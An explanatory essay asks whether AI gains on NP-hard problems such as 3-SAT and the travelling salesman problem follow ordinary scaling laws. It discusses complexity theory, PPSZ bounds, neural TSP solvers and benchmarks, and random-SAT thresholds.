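# Do AI gains on hard combinatorial problems follow ordinary scaling trends?

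## What a hard combinatorial problem is and what a scaling trend measures

A combinatorial problem is a search through a finite collection of arrangements for one with a desired property. The arrangements might be settings of switches or orders in which to visit cities. A computer could in principle list them all, but there are too many to list in practice. Over the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks to find good arrangements directly. More recently, they have used large language models to write search programs and to prove theorems about how fast any search can be.

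In other parts of machine learning, performance improves along regular curves as developers train with more computation. Researchers call these curves scaling laws and use them to plan large training runs. Gains on hard combinatorial problems might follow the same pattern, come in jumps, or run into limits in the problem itself that would stop any method. The answer matters for forecasts of AI doing research, because much of research is also a search for things that are hard to find and easy to check.

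### Three problems

SAT (satisfiability) is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For example, the formula (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z) has three variables, which allow eight combinations of values. Two of these make the formula true. In one, x and z are true and y is false, and in the other, y is true and x and z are false. Each additional variable doubles the number of combinations, so a formula with n variables has $2^n$, or about $10^{30}$ when n is 100. Theorists mostly study 3-SAT, the version in which each clause (a bracketed part of the formula) joins three variables or negated variables with "or".

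The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Four cities at the corners of a 3 km by 4 km rectangle allow three possible tours. The one around the edge is 14 km long, and the two that use both diagonals are 16 km and 18 km. A program that returned the 16 km tour would have an optimality gap, the excess over the best solution, of about 14 per cent. Ten cities allow 181,440 tours, and twenty allow about $6 \times 10^{16}$.

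Searching for a construction means looking for an explicit mathematical object with a required property. For example, a ruler with marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6 measures every whole distance from 1 to 6 exactly once. A Golomb ruler is one on which no distance repeats, and mathematicians look for the shortest one with a given number of marks. AI systems have searched for larger constructions, such as sets, graphs and matrices.

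For any of these problems, a computer can check a candidate in almost no time by putting values into a formula, adding up the legs of a tour or listing the distances on a ruler. But adding up the legs shows only that a tour is 14 km long. Showing that no shorter tour exists takes a separate argument, which for a large set of cities can take far more computing time than finding the tour did.

### What NP-hard means

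Computer scientists count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The lecture slides *Exponential-Time Algorithms for NP Problems* define NP as the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For SAT, the certificate is a list of variable values that makes the formula true. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for one NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. SAT and the travelling salesman problem are both NP-hard.

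Nobody has found such a method, but the conjecture that none exists, P ≠ NP, is still unproved. According to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. He writes that theorists have regarded this algebraic analogue as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Without a fast method, one can still try every possible certificate. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) notes that for SAT this means trying up to $2^n$ assignments.

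NP-hard problems are not all equally hard, though, and a faster algorithm for one may not speed up another, because translating between them can enlarge the input enough to cancel the gain. Lance Fortnow gives a current example in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). OpenAI published a new algorithm for SAT in October 2026, but it does not improve on existing algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, because writing a tour problem as a formula takes too many variables. The best exact algorithms for tours still need roughly $2^n$ steps for n cities.

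### Worst cases and typical cases

An instance is one concrete case of a problem, such as one formula or one set of cities. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances. A running-time guarantee has to hold for the hardest formula of every size, even if that formula never comes up in practice. Engineers who verify chip designs give SAT solvers formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables and usually get an answer, because those formulas have a structure in which fixing a few variables determines the values of many others. Random formulas lack that structure and become hard at far smaller sizes, especially near the satisfiability threshold, the ratio of clauses to variables at which solutions typically disappear. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) puts this ratio at no more than 4.268 for random 3-SAT.

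So a neural network can score well on a benchmark of typical instances without contradicting complexity theory, yet fail on instances of the same size from a different source.

NP-hardness also doesn't apply to a single instance, because it describes how the computation required grows over an infinite family of inputs. A single question, such as the length of the shortest ruler with 30 marks, has one fixed answer that a program could store. Many AI results on constructions concern single objects like this, which are hard in the ordinary sense that people searched for a long time and found nothing.

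### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is usually a power law that relates a model's error to what its developers put in. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts data it has not seen; for a language model, that usually means predicting the next piece of text. C is training compute, although model size or the amount of data can take its place. A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to measurements, and $L_\infty$ is a floor that the loss approaches and never crosses. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives

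$$\log(L - L_\infty) = \log A - \alpha \log C,$$

which is a straight line with slope −α on a chart with logarithmic axes.

Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the compute then cuts the excess loss, the part above the floor, by 11 per cent, and halving it takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, about a million. Small exponents are common in language-model experiments, so large increases in compute can produce modest reductions in loss.

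Kaplan and colleagues reported power laws of this kind for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), with model size, data and training compute as the inputs. The pattern is ordinary in that each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining excess, so a developer can fit the line on small runs and roughly predict what a large run will achieve. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the fit as a local empirical model, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes. There is no agreed explanation for the power laws. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), a popular suggestion is that they come from the training data, which contain power laws of their own, for instance in how often different words occur.

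The ordinary scaling law includes a floor below which loss cannot fall. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) gives the standard interpretation of this floor as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that remains however good the model is. A greater difficulty for combinatorial problems is that loss is an average over many small predictions, while a program either finds a satisfying assignment or does not. The power law for loss does not determine how loss translates into success, and that translation can by itself create jumps.

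### Axes and shapes

A scaling trend is any regular relation between performance and an input. In the classic charts, the input is training compute, the computation a developer uses before anyone uses the model. Another input is the inference budget, the computation or money a user spends running the finished model on a task, for example by letting it reason for longer or make a thousand attempts instead of one. More of one input can make up for less of the other, so a chart that shows only one may mislead.

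Release date is the most convenient axis because dates are public, while compute figures often are not. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a laboratory may change the training compute, the data, the training method and the search software around the model between two releases. A curve plotted against release date combines the effects of all these changes.

Instance size, by contrast, is a property of the problem. A researcher can test one system on increasingly large formulas and record how its success rate falls. Or the researcher can fix a success rate, say 90 per cent, and measure each new system's performance by the largest formula size at which it reaches that rate.

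Curves on such charts can be smooth, step-like or capped. A smooth curve changes steadily along the chosen axis, a step-like curve has long flat stretches broken by jumps, and a capped curve levels off at a limit. The choice of axis affects the shape. For example, a record plotted against calendar time is always step-like because it stays the same until someone breaks it, so the flat stretches are not evidence that the underlying ability stopped improving.

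### Three sorts of cap

A curve can level off for quite different reasons, and the curve alone does not reveal which one applies.

A trend line can go flat because the solver has reached a proven optimum. The 14 km tour is the shortest there is, so a solver that finds it cannot improve on it. Matrix multiplication is another example. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about $n^\omega$ steps, where ω is the smallest exponent that any method can approach. The schoolbook method gives 3, and Volker Strassen lowered this to about 2.81 in the late 1960s. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) was astonished by the result, mostly because he had not expected anyone to be able to prove a lower bound above 2. No future system will find a method with exponent 2.2, however much compute it has. A flat line at a proven optimum therefore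 means that no further progress is possible on that measure, though methods that are faster at practical sizes may still be possible.

An exponentially growing running time is a softer limit, because more compute always helps, but each fixed increase in size multiplies the compute needed. The limit is also unproven. For more than two decades, theorists derived hundreds of results from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant c above zero. In late October 2026, results in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it within about a day of each other. The notation $2^{o(n)}$ means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Here it does so only barely, so the limit has moved only slightly, though it may move again. Brunner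 and colleagues point out that an older, weaker assumption from 1990 remains plausible. In its equivalent form for 3-SAT, it rules out a running time of $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for every fixed ε above zero.

The remaining possibility is that the target does not exist. For example, five marks on a ruler make ten distances, but no ruler of length 10 with five marks measures each distance from 1 to 10 exactly once. Its four gaps would have to be 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. The 1 cannot be next to the 2, because together they would repeat the distance 3, or next to the 3, because together they would repeat the 4. So the 1 must be at one end, next to the 4, which leaves the 2 and the 3 side by side, and both pairs measure 5. For larger objects, no such argument may be available. Until somebody finds one, we can't tell whether an object is missing or just very rare, because in both cases every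 amount of search tried so far has found nothing.

### One algorithm on several axes

The best-studied guarantee for 3-SAT comes from PPSZ, an algorithm named after its inventors Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane. It goes through the variables in random order. If a small group of clauses already forces a variable's value, the algorithm sets it; otherwise it picks true or false at random. A single run is quick but usually fails, so the algorithm needs many runs. Jiang and Cai (2026), in *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT*, explain how many. When a formula with n variables has exactly one solution, the clauses force each variable with a probability of at least about 0.614 (in the limit, 2 − 2 ln 2). That leaves roughly 0.386n random choices that must all be correct, which takes about $2^{0.386n}$ runs, or $1.307^n$. For 3-SAT in general, Jiang and Cai proved a bound of $1.307031578^n$ in July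 2026.

If we ignore the smaller factors, so that a formula with n variables takes exactly $1.307^n$ steps to solve, a thousandfold increase in compute adds about 26 variables (log 1000 / log 1.307) to the largest formula we can solve, whatever the starting point.

| Steps available | Largest n within reach | Assignments such a formula has | Solves a 120-variable formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{9}$ | 77 | about $10^{23}$ | no |
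| $10^{12}$ | 103 | about $10^{31}$ | no |
| $10^{15}$ | 129 | about $10^{39}$ | yes |
| $10^{18}$ | 154 | about $10^{46}$ | yes |

The same algorithm can appear to follow different trends depending on how its results are plotted. The number of variables plotted against the logarithm of compute gives a straight line. With compute on an ordinary axis, the same numbers rise steeply at first and then appear to flatten. Plotting the size of the search space makes progress look faster, because every thousandfold increase in compute enlarges it about 58 million times. A benchmark made up only of 120-variable formulas would show a jump from total failure to total success at around $10^{14}$ steps.

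Multiplying compute by a given factor adds a fixed number of variables to the size within reach, while an algorithm with a lower base multiplies that size. Hertli's *3-SAT Faster and Simpler* (2011) traces the proven base for general 3-SAT from 1.3633 in 1998 through 1.33334 and 1.32373 to about 1.307. At a budget of $10^{12}$ steps, this improvement raised the reachable size from 89 variables to 103, or 16 per cent, and the percentage is the same at any budget. Progress since then has been tiny. Scheder's *PPSZ is better than you think* (2024) implies a base of 1.307031594 for general formulas, and going from that base to Jiang and Cai's cuts the guaranteed running time at 1,000 variables by about 0.001 per cent.

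Theorists care most about how algorithms behave as n grows without limit, and by that standard the October 2026 algorithms outdo all of this work combined. Their exponent is on the order of $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$, so for large enough n their running time is smaller than $1.307^n$ by any chosen factor. But Majdoddin (2026) estimates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that even an improved version of Anthropic's method overtakes the best older algorithms only beyond about $2^{8.6 \text{ billion}}$ variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search on every input that would fit in any computer's memory.

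## Neural networks on the travelling salesman problem

Theorists can prove how many runs of PPSZ are enough. They have no such guarantee for neural networks, so researchers have to measure how tours improve with more training and worsen with more cities. Most use cities placed at random in a square, because these maps are very easy to generate and strong conventional programs exist for comparison.

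Concorde, the leading exact program, finds a tour and proves that it is optimal. Basson and Preux (2026), in *Leveraging Structural Constraints for Diffusion-based Neural TSP Solvers*, put its running time for 1,000 cities at about ten minutes on a laptop. Keld Helsgaun's LKH3 usually finds an optimal or nearly optimal tour much sooner, but doesn't prove that the tour is optimal. It starts from a complete tour and improves it by exchanging a few roads at a time.

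The simplest exchange of this sort is 2-opt, which removes two roads and reconnects the pieces the other way if that makes the tour shorter. On the 3 km by 4 km rectangle, the 16 km tour uses both diagonals. Replacing them with the two 4 km sides gives the 14 km tour. On larger maps, 2-opt often stops at a tour that no single exchange of two roads can improve, although much shorter tours exist. LKH3 finds shorter tours because it considers exchanging more roads at once.

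### How a network produces a tour

A construction network builds the tour one city at a time. Given the map and the cities visited so far, it assigns each unvisited city a probability of coming next. The program moves to one of them and runs the network again, until no city is left. The probability of a whole tour π on a map G is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$p(\pi \mid G) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(\pi_t \mid \pi_1, \dots, \pi_{t-1}, G)$$

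A greedy program always takes the most probable city and cannot undo a bad early choice. Beam search keeps several partial tours and extends them side by side. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gap of 0.464 per cent for a small network run greedily on random 100-city maps. With a beam of 512 partial tours, the same network reached 0.0059 per cent but took far more computing time.

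A diffusion network handles all the roads at once. It represents a tour as a square table with an entry for every pair of cities, 1 if the tour uses the road between them and 0 if not. During training, researchers add noise to the table of an optimal tour by changing entries at random, and the network learns to remove it. To solve a new map, the program starts from a random table and uses the network to remove the noise in a few steps.

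The result is a table of probabilities, and the most probable roads often form several separate loops. Basson and Preux describe the usual way to build a single tour from the table. The program adds roads in order of probability, skipping any that would give a city a third road or close a loop before every city is included. It then improves the complete tour with 2-opt.

GenSCO, which Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Generation as Search Operator for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion-Based Combinatorial Optimization*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, starts from a damaged tour instead of noise. It uses a flow model, which learns to move along a straight line between two tables:

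$$x_t = t\,x_{\text{damaged}} + (1-t)\,x_{\text{optimal}}$$

The network receives a point on this line and predicts the optimal end. To solve a problem, the program moves from t = 1 to t = 0, usually in four steps, and repairs the result to make a valid tour. It then damages that tour with random 2-opt moves and starts another round, keeping the best tour so far. Each round takes little compute, so the program can run hundreds of them.

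### Training with and without solved examples

Supervised training uses maps paired with good tours, which usually come from the solvers Concorde or LKH3. For a construction network, each step of the tour is a prediction task, much like predicting the next word of a text, and training raises the probability of the city that the solved tour visits next.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to measure the length of a tour. The network produces a tour, receives the negative of the tour's length as a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to shorter tours than expected. This avoids solving maps in advance, but one number for a whole tour carries much less information than the correct next city at every step.

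The solved examples used for training also need not be optimal. Li and colleagues trained one version of GenSCO on tours from plain 2-opt, which were 1.92 per cent longer than optimal on 100-city maps. The trained program's tours were only 0.014 per cent longer than optimal, because its repeated search found improvements that the examples lacked. On 500-city maps, the same approach reduced the excess length from 7.0 to 1.7 per cent.

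### How the gap grows with the problem

In *Complexity Scaling Laws for Neural Models using Combinatorial Optimization*, Weissman, Krumdick and Abbott (2025) measured how tour quality changes when the problem grows but the network stays the same size. They trained construction networks on random square maps and recorded how much longer the networks' tours were, on average, than the optimal tour, in units of the square's side rather than as a percentage.

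The researchers first trained networks of twelve sizes, from about 60,000 to 6 million parameters, on maps of 20 cities. Then they fixed the network size and trained a separate network for each number of cities from 5 to 50, in steps of five. They tried to train each network until it stopped improving, so that only its size would limit its performance. Finally, they kept the number of cities at 10 or 20 and placed them in spaces of up to 100 dimensions. The table gives their fitted formulas for the extra length s.

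| What varied | Formula for s | Reinforcement | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | $(k/N)^{\alpha}$ | α = 0.582 | α = 0.712 |
| Training compute, C | $(k/C)^{\alpha}$ | α = 0.439 | α = 0.555 |
| Cities, n | $((n-\gamma)/k)^{\alpha}$ | α = 1.86, γ = 4.99, k = 191 | α = 1.69, γ = 4.99, k = 224 |
| Dimensions, d (10 cities) | $\beta - k\psi^{-d}$ | β = 0.053, ψ = 1.18, k = 0.072 | not run |
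| Dimensions, d (20 cities) | $\beta - k\psi^{-d}$ | β = 0.209, ψ = 1.66, k = 0.557 | not run |

The formulas for parameters and compute are ordinary scaling laws. They have no separate floor because s already excludes the optimal length. The exponents are large compared with those for language models. Doubling the parameters cuts the gap by a third when the network is trained by reinforcement learning and by 39 per cent when it is trained on solved examples.

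The gap grows faster than the number of cities. The reinforcement formula gives an extra length of about 0.009 at 20 cities and 0.043 at 40, or roughly 0.2 and 0.8 per cent of the optimal tour. Over the same range, the number of possible tours grows more than $10^{29}$-fold. The network's error therefore grows as a modest power of the number of cities, far more slowly than the search space.

The formula must fail once there are enough cities. A random tour's extra length grows only roughly in proportion to the number of cities, so at around 40,000 cities the formula would predict that a trained network does worse than chance. Weissman and colleagues expect the growth to slow well before that.

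Adding dimensions makes the map harder to represent without changing the number of tours, and the gap levels off as dimensions increase. For 20 cities, the formula gives a gap of 0.007 in two dimensions and 0.206 in ten, close to the limit of 0.209. The limit exists for a geometric reason, which is that even a random tour's extra length approaches a constant as dimensions increase. The fits stop at ten or twelve dimensions because networks for higher dimensions performed worse than the trend predicted, apparently because they needed more training.

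Weissman and colleagues then ran plain 2-opt from random tours and found similar curves without any learning. In high dimensions, its gap also levelled off, at 0.057 for ten cities, against 0.053 for the network. The resemblance was weaker with more cities. When 2-opt ran until no move could shorten the tour, its gap grew almost linearly. The gap grew as a steeper power only when they stopped 2-opt after a fixed number of moves, with exponents from 1.27 (5 moves) to 2.09 (25 moves). A network of fixed size might therefore behave like a search stopped early. But similar curves can have different causes, and the exponent for 2-opt depends on when it stops.

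These trends are all smooth, but they cover a narrow range. Each point comes from a single training run, and the reinforcement learning fit leaves out the 50-city network, which ended far above the trend. The experiments include no clustered or real maps and no other combinatorial problems. Tours in the plane are also easier to approximate than solutions to most NP-hard problems. Measured by average length, a tour that narrowly misses the optimum counts as almost perfect, so the share of maps solved exactly could follow a quite different curve.

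Network size predicts performance less reliably than these fits suggest. Luo and colleagues trained twelve construction networks with 1.3 million to 144 million parameters on 100-city maps. A single power law fitted to all twelve was off by 34 per cent on average, and half of the networks beat a larger one. The fit was much better when they separated depth (the number of layers) from width (the amount of information each layer holds per city). Doubling the parameters by adding layers roughly halved the gap, while doubling them by adding width reduced it by 15 to 24 per cent.

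Weissman and colleagues varied only the width of their networks, and expected that varying depth would have much the same effect. Luo and colleagues stopped training every network after 60,000 steps, so deep networks may lead partly because they learn faster. Either way, a curve fitted to one family of networks can give badly wrong predictions for another family of the same size.

### GenSCO against LKH3

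Li and colleagues trained GenSCO on 1.28 million solved maps of 100 cities, 128,000 of 500 cities and 128,000 of 1,000 cities. They then compared it with LKH3 on new random maps of the same sizes. The times below are for a whole test set, which had 1,280 maps at 100 cities and 128 at each of the larger sizes.

| Cities | Gap reached | GenSCO | LKH3 | GenSCO's speed relative to LKH3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
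| 100 | 0.000% | 6 s | 14.1 min | 141 times |
| 500 | about 0.02% | 5 s | 42–50 s | about 10 times |
| 500 | 0.011% | 36 s | 1.1 min | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | about 0.035% | 3.9 min | 2.2 min | 0.6 times |

The factor of 141 depends on the last printed digit of the gap. LKH3 had reached 0.001 per cent after 2.5 minutes, 25 times as long as GenSCO needed, and spent the remaining time on the last thousandth of a per cent. GenSCO also runs on a graphics processor, which LKH3 was not written to use, and the comparison leaves out the time spent on training and on solving the training maps. Still, it is an advance for a learned program to beat LKH3 at all on maps of 500 cities, since earlier diffusion solvers took minutes to reach gaps of several tenths of a per cent on maps of that size.

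GenSCO's gap shrinks smoothly but slowly with more search time. On 1,000 cities, running it about fifteen times as long reduced the gap from 0.063 to 0.036 per cent, whereas LKH3 went from 0.035 to 0.005 per cent with less than three times the running time. The two solvers' curves of gap against running time therefore cross, at a gap of about 0.01 per cent for 500 cities and 0.04 per cent for 1,000. GenSCO may be preferable for finding a good tour quickly, but LKH3 is better for reaching the smallest gaps.

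GenSCO's performance also depends heavily on the maps it trained on. A version trained on 100-city maps had a gap of 5.4 per cent on 1,000-city maps, compared with 0.05 per cent for the version trained on maps of that size. Li and colleagues also tested GenSCO on TSPLIB, a standard library of test maps, many of them from real applications. The average gap was 0.36 per cent on its maps of 200 to 1,000 cities, but on one 493-city map the gap was 3.9 per cent.

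### FrontierCO and larger instances

*FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 learned solvers on eight combinatorial problems. Most of the solvers are neural networks, and three are language-model agents, which write a search program and revise it after seeing its scores. The paper revises *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Contemporary ML-Based Solvers for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025).

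Each problem has an easy set, which the best conventional programs now handle well, and a hard set of open or very demanding instances. For the travelling salesman problem, the easy set has 29 TSPLIB maps with 1,002 to 18,512 cities, and the hard set has 19 maps with 10,000 to 10 million cities.

Every solver had up to an hour per instance on one processor core, and the neural networks also had a graphics processor. Feng and colleagues calculate the gap by dividing the difference between a solver's solution and the best known one by the larger of the two values, so a tour twice as long as the best known one has a gap of 50 per cent. A solver that returns no valid solution gets a gap of 100 per cent. The table shows average gaps in per cent, first for the easy set and then for the hard set. For the learned solvers, it shows the best result any of them achieved on each set, which slightly overstates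 their performance because no single solver achieved all of these results.

| Problem | Human-designed solver | Best neural solver | Best language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 0.03 / 2.89 | 2.51 / 21.34 | 5.65 / 32.00 |
| Vehicle routing with limited capacity | 0.11 / 6.74 | 1.97 / 11.35 | 3.86 / 6.52 |
| Largest set of nodes with no two linked | 1.51 / 2.65 | 6.29 / 5.24 | 1.30 / 4.02 |
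| Smallest set of nodes that neighbours all others | 0.00 / 0.63 | 66.21 / 100 | 6.19 / 5.71 |
| Placing facilities with limited capacity | 0.00 / 0.01 | 3.22 / 55.35 | 7.31 / 7.41 |
| Choosing a fixed number of centres for customers | 0.53 / 0.32 | 42.91 / 100 | 2.84 / 70.64 |
| Scheduling jobs on flexible machines | 0.00 / 0.01 | 12.78 / 1.03 | 5.05 / 1.14 |
| Cheapest tree joining given nodes | 0.00 / 0.50 | 14.00 / 13.10 | 8.29 / 5.82 |

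Human-designed solvers won 14 of the 16 comparisons. Agents narrowly won the other two, on the easy instances of finding sets of unlinked nodes and the hard instances of vehicle routing. The agents ran on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They also tested their draft programs for finding tours on maps of only 1,000 cities before being evaluated on maps of 10 million.

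A network can greatly improve a weak search method and still leave it far behind a strong one. On the easy tours, 2-opt alone left a gap of 20.1 per cent. DIFUSCO, a diffusion network that uses 2-opt for repair, reduced the gap to 4.2 per cent, but LKH3's gap was only 0.03 per cent.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

Feng and colleagues did not test GenSCO, so their results do not contradict its timings. The two comparisons also barely overlap in problem size, because GenSCO's largest random maps have 1,000 cities and FrontierCO's easy set starts at that size. GenSCO computes a score for every pair of cities, so ten million cities would require $10^{14}$ scores, too many for any graphics processor to hold.

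Construction networks have a similar problem with time. LEHD, one of these networks, had a gap of 0.72 per cent on a standard set of random maps in earlier work, but 10 per cent on FrontierCO's easy maps and 77 per cent on the hard ones. On the largest map, it would have to run ten million times to build one tour, and it returned nothing within the hour, so its average on the hard set mixes poor tours with missing ones. SIL, a network designed for large maps, returned a tour every time but still had a gap of 21 per cent.

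The number of cities only partly explains the gaps. In a quick test on individual TSPLIB maps, DIFUSCO had a gap of 3.5 per cent on one with 4,461 cities and 28.4 per cent on one with 1,400, so the layout of the cities evidently mattered more. Feng and colleagues also tried maps on which the distance from A to B can differ from the distance back. On a set of these with at most 932 cities each, a network built for such problems had a gap of 15.5 per cent, against 0.08 per cent for LKH3.

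The two papers also measure performance differently. Li and colleagues measured how quickly a solver reaches a tiny gap on a map of a familiar type, a gap that LKH3 also reaches eventually. Feng and colleagues measured how good a solver's solution is after at most an hour on an unfamiliar instance. When they set every program to run fast, LKH3 took 5 seconds on 18,512 cities and came within 1.22 per cent of the best known tour, while SIL took 41 seconds and came within 5.56 per cent.

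Neither paper found a limit inherent to the problem. LKH3 finds much better tours on an ordinary computer, so a neural solver that levels off earlier is limited by its design, training or search budget.

### Results from 2026

The most encouraging new evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, who trained their largest network only on random maps of 100 cities and then tested it on TSPLIB maps of up to 5,000. Its average gap was 1.3 per cent, compared with 5.3 per cent for the best of three earlier construction networks. On maps with more than 500 cities, the gap fell from 9.7 to 1.9 per cent. Much of the improvement came from greater depth, so ordinary scaling did carry over here to maps unlike the training data. The network has not caught up with LKH3, which had an average gap of 0.03 per cent on FrontierCO's easy set, where many of the maps are larger.

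Basson and Preux improved an existing diffusion-type solver without retraining it. They turn the network's output into a valid tour and apply 2-opt after every step instead of only at the end. On random maps, the average gap fell to 0.17 per cent for 500 cities and 0.31 per cent for 1,000, and they report that the method matches LKH3's balance of time and quality at the larger size. That comparison depends on how LKH3 is run. In Li and colleagues' tests, it reached a gap one-ninth as large in 2.2 minutes. On TSPLIB maps of 100 to 10,000 cities, Basson and Preux's tours were about 1 per cent worse than LKH3's for the same running time, although they were consistently better on one map of 3,795 cities.

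Another approach combines a neural network with LKH3, which saves time by considering only a few promising roads at each city. The choice of those roads affects how well LKH3 works. In *Connected by Construction* (2026), a network trained on 100-city maps proposes five roads per city and a starting tour for maps of any size, without retraining. LKH3 then searches with fewer roads to consider.

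## Neural networks and language models on random satisfiability formulas

On random maps, the number of cities is the only simple control over difficulty. Random formulas have a second control, the ratio of clauses to variables. Raising this ratio takes formulas of a fixed size from trivial to very hard and back to fairly easy, so researchers can see where each kind of solver starts to fail.

### The satisfiability threshold

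To make a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses, a program picks three different variables for each clause and negates each of them with probability 1/2. A clause is false only when all three of its parts are false, so it rules out one-eighth of all assignments. On average, a formula therefore has

$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^m$$

satisfying assignments. Above about 5.19 clauses per variable, this average shrinks towards zero as n grows, so almost every large formula is unsatisfiable. Most formulas lose their last solution well before that, at a ratio near 4.27. A formula with 100 variables and 427 clauses has about 220,000 solutions on average, yet roughly half of all such formulas have none. A small share of formulas with huge numbers of solutions pulls up the average.

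The change from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable becomes more abrupt as formulas grow. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, calls a variable frozen if it has the same value in every satisfying assignment. A new clause makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable exactly when all three of its variables are frozen at the wrong values. If f of the n variables are frozen, a random clause does this with a probability of about $(f/2n)^3$. That is one in 8 million when 1 per cent of the variables are frozen, and one in 64 when half are. So if half of a formula's variables are frozen, another hundred random clauses will probably make it unsatisfiable, even if it has a million variables.

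Mathematicians proved in 1999 that the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable is abrupt, but they could not show that it settles at one fixed ratio of clauses to variables as n grows. According to Gamarnik, Carenini proved this in 2026 for every clause length of three or more, and OpenAI's model produced another proof soon after. Neither result gives the ratio for 3-SAT. A calculation from statistical physics puts it at 4.267, and rigorous bounds place it between 3.52 and 4.268. The upper bound was 4.4898 until October 2026, according to *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, which proves the new one. Large language models did most of the work on that proof, and the author checked it in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs.

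Search takes longest near the threshold. A conventional solver such as MiniSat sets variables one at a time, works out what each choice forces, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. At low ratios, solutions are so common that it rarely has to backtrack. At high ratios, every choice forces many others, so contradictions appear early and the solver can discard large parts of the search. Near the threshold, solutions are scarce or absent, and a wrong choice may lead to a contradiction only after many further choices. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, measured a pronounced peak in MiniSat's running time there.

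### Clusters of solutions and the overlap gap

The arrangement of the solutions also matters. At low ratios, one can get from almost any solution to almost any other by changing a few variables at a time without leaving the set of solutions. At higher ratios, the set splits into an enormous number of separate clusters. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) puts this split at a ratio of 3.86 for 3-SAT and 9.38 for 4-SAT, which has four variables per clause. For 4-SAT, a few large clusters begin to hold most of the solutions at 9.547, and the solutions disappear at 9.931.

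Clusters suggest that search is hard, but *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) points out that they do not prove it. A related property, the overlap gap, does lead to proofs of hardness. A problem has an overlap gap if any two good solutions are either very similar or very different. With 1,000 variables, for example, two good assignments might agree on more than 900 variables or fewer than 700, but never on a number in between.

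Stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when one clause changes, fail when there is an overlap gap. Suppose the clauses of a random formula are replaced one by one until none of the originals is left. The algorithm's first and last answers are for unrelated formulas, so they differ on many variables. Since each replacement changes the answer only slightly, some answer along the way must have an intermediate overlap with the first. If the gap holds across all the formulas on the path, no good assignment has that overlap, so the algorithm must have failed on at least one of them. Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, presents this as a general method for ruling out large classes of algorithms. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) lists several classes that theorists have ruled out on particular problems, including local algorithms on sparse graphs, low-depth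 circuits, and online algorithms, which must fix each value before reading the rest of the input.

The method applies only to stable algorithms. In XOR-SAT, each clause requires an odd or an even number of its variables to be true. Its solutions are also disconnected, but as *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) notes, Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for linear equations, always solves it in polynomial time. Gaussian elimination is unstable because changing one clause can alter much of the answer, so the method does not rule it out. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) cites other random problems that have an overlap gap but are easy to solve.

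The effect of the geometry also depends on clause length. For long clauses of k variables, solutions exist up to a clause-to-variable ratio of about $2^k \ln 2$, but the best fast algorithms with a proven guarantee reach only about $2^k \ln k / k$. For 3-SAT, simple search programs get very close to the threshold, so 3-SAT is a less demanding test.

### How a graph network reads a formula

A graph neural network represents the formula as a graph in which each variable and each clause is a node. An edge connects each variable to each clause that contains it and records whether the variable is negated there. Every node holds a list of numbers. In each round, the variables send their clauses messages computed from these numbers. Each clause combines the messages it receives, updates its own numbers and sends messages back. After many rounds, the network converts each variable's numbers into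 a probability that the variable is true. Because every node follows the same learned rules, one network can process a formula of any size.

Information travels one step along the graph per round. With a fixed number of rounds, changing a clause affects only the variables near it, so the network is stable and an overlap gap can prevent it from succeeding. Skenderi and colleagues point out that this argument no longer holds when the number of rounds grows with the size of the formula.

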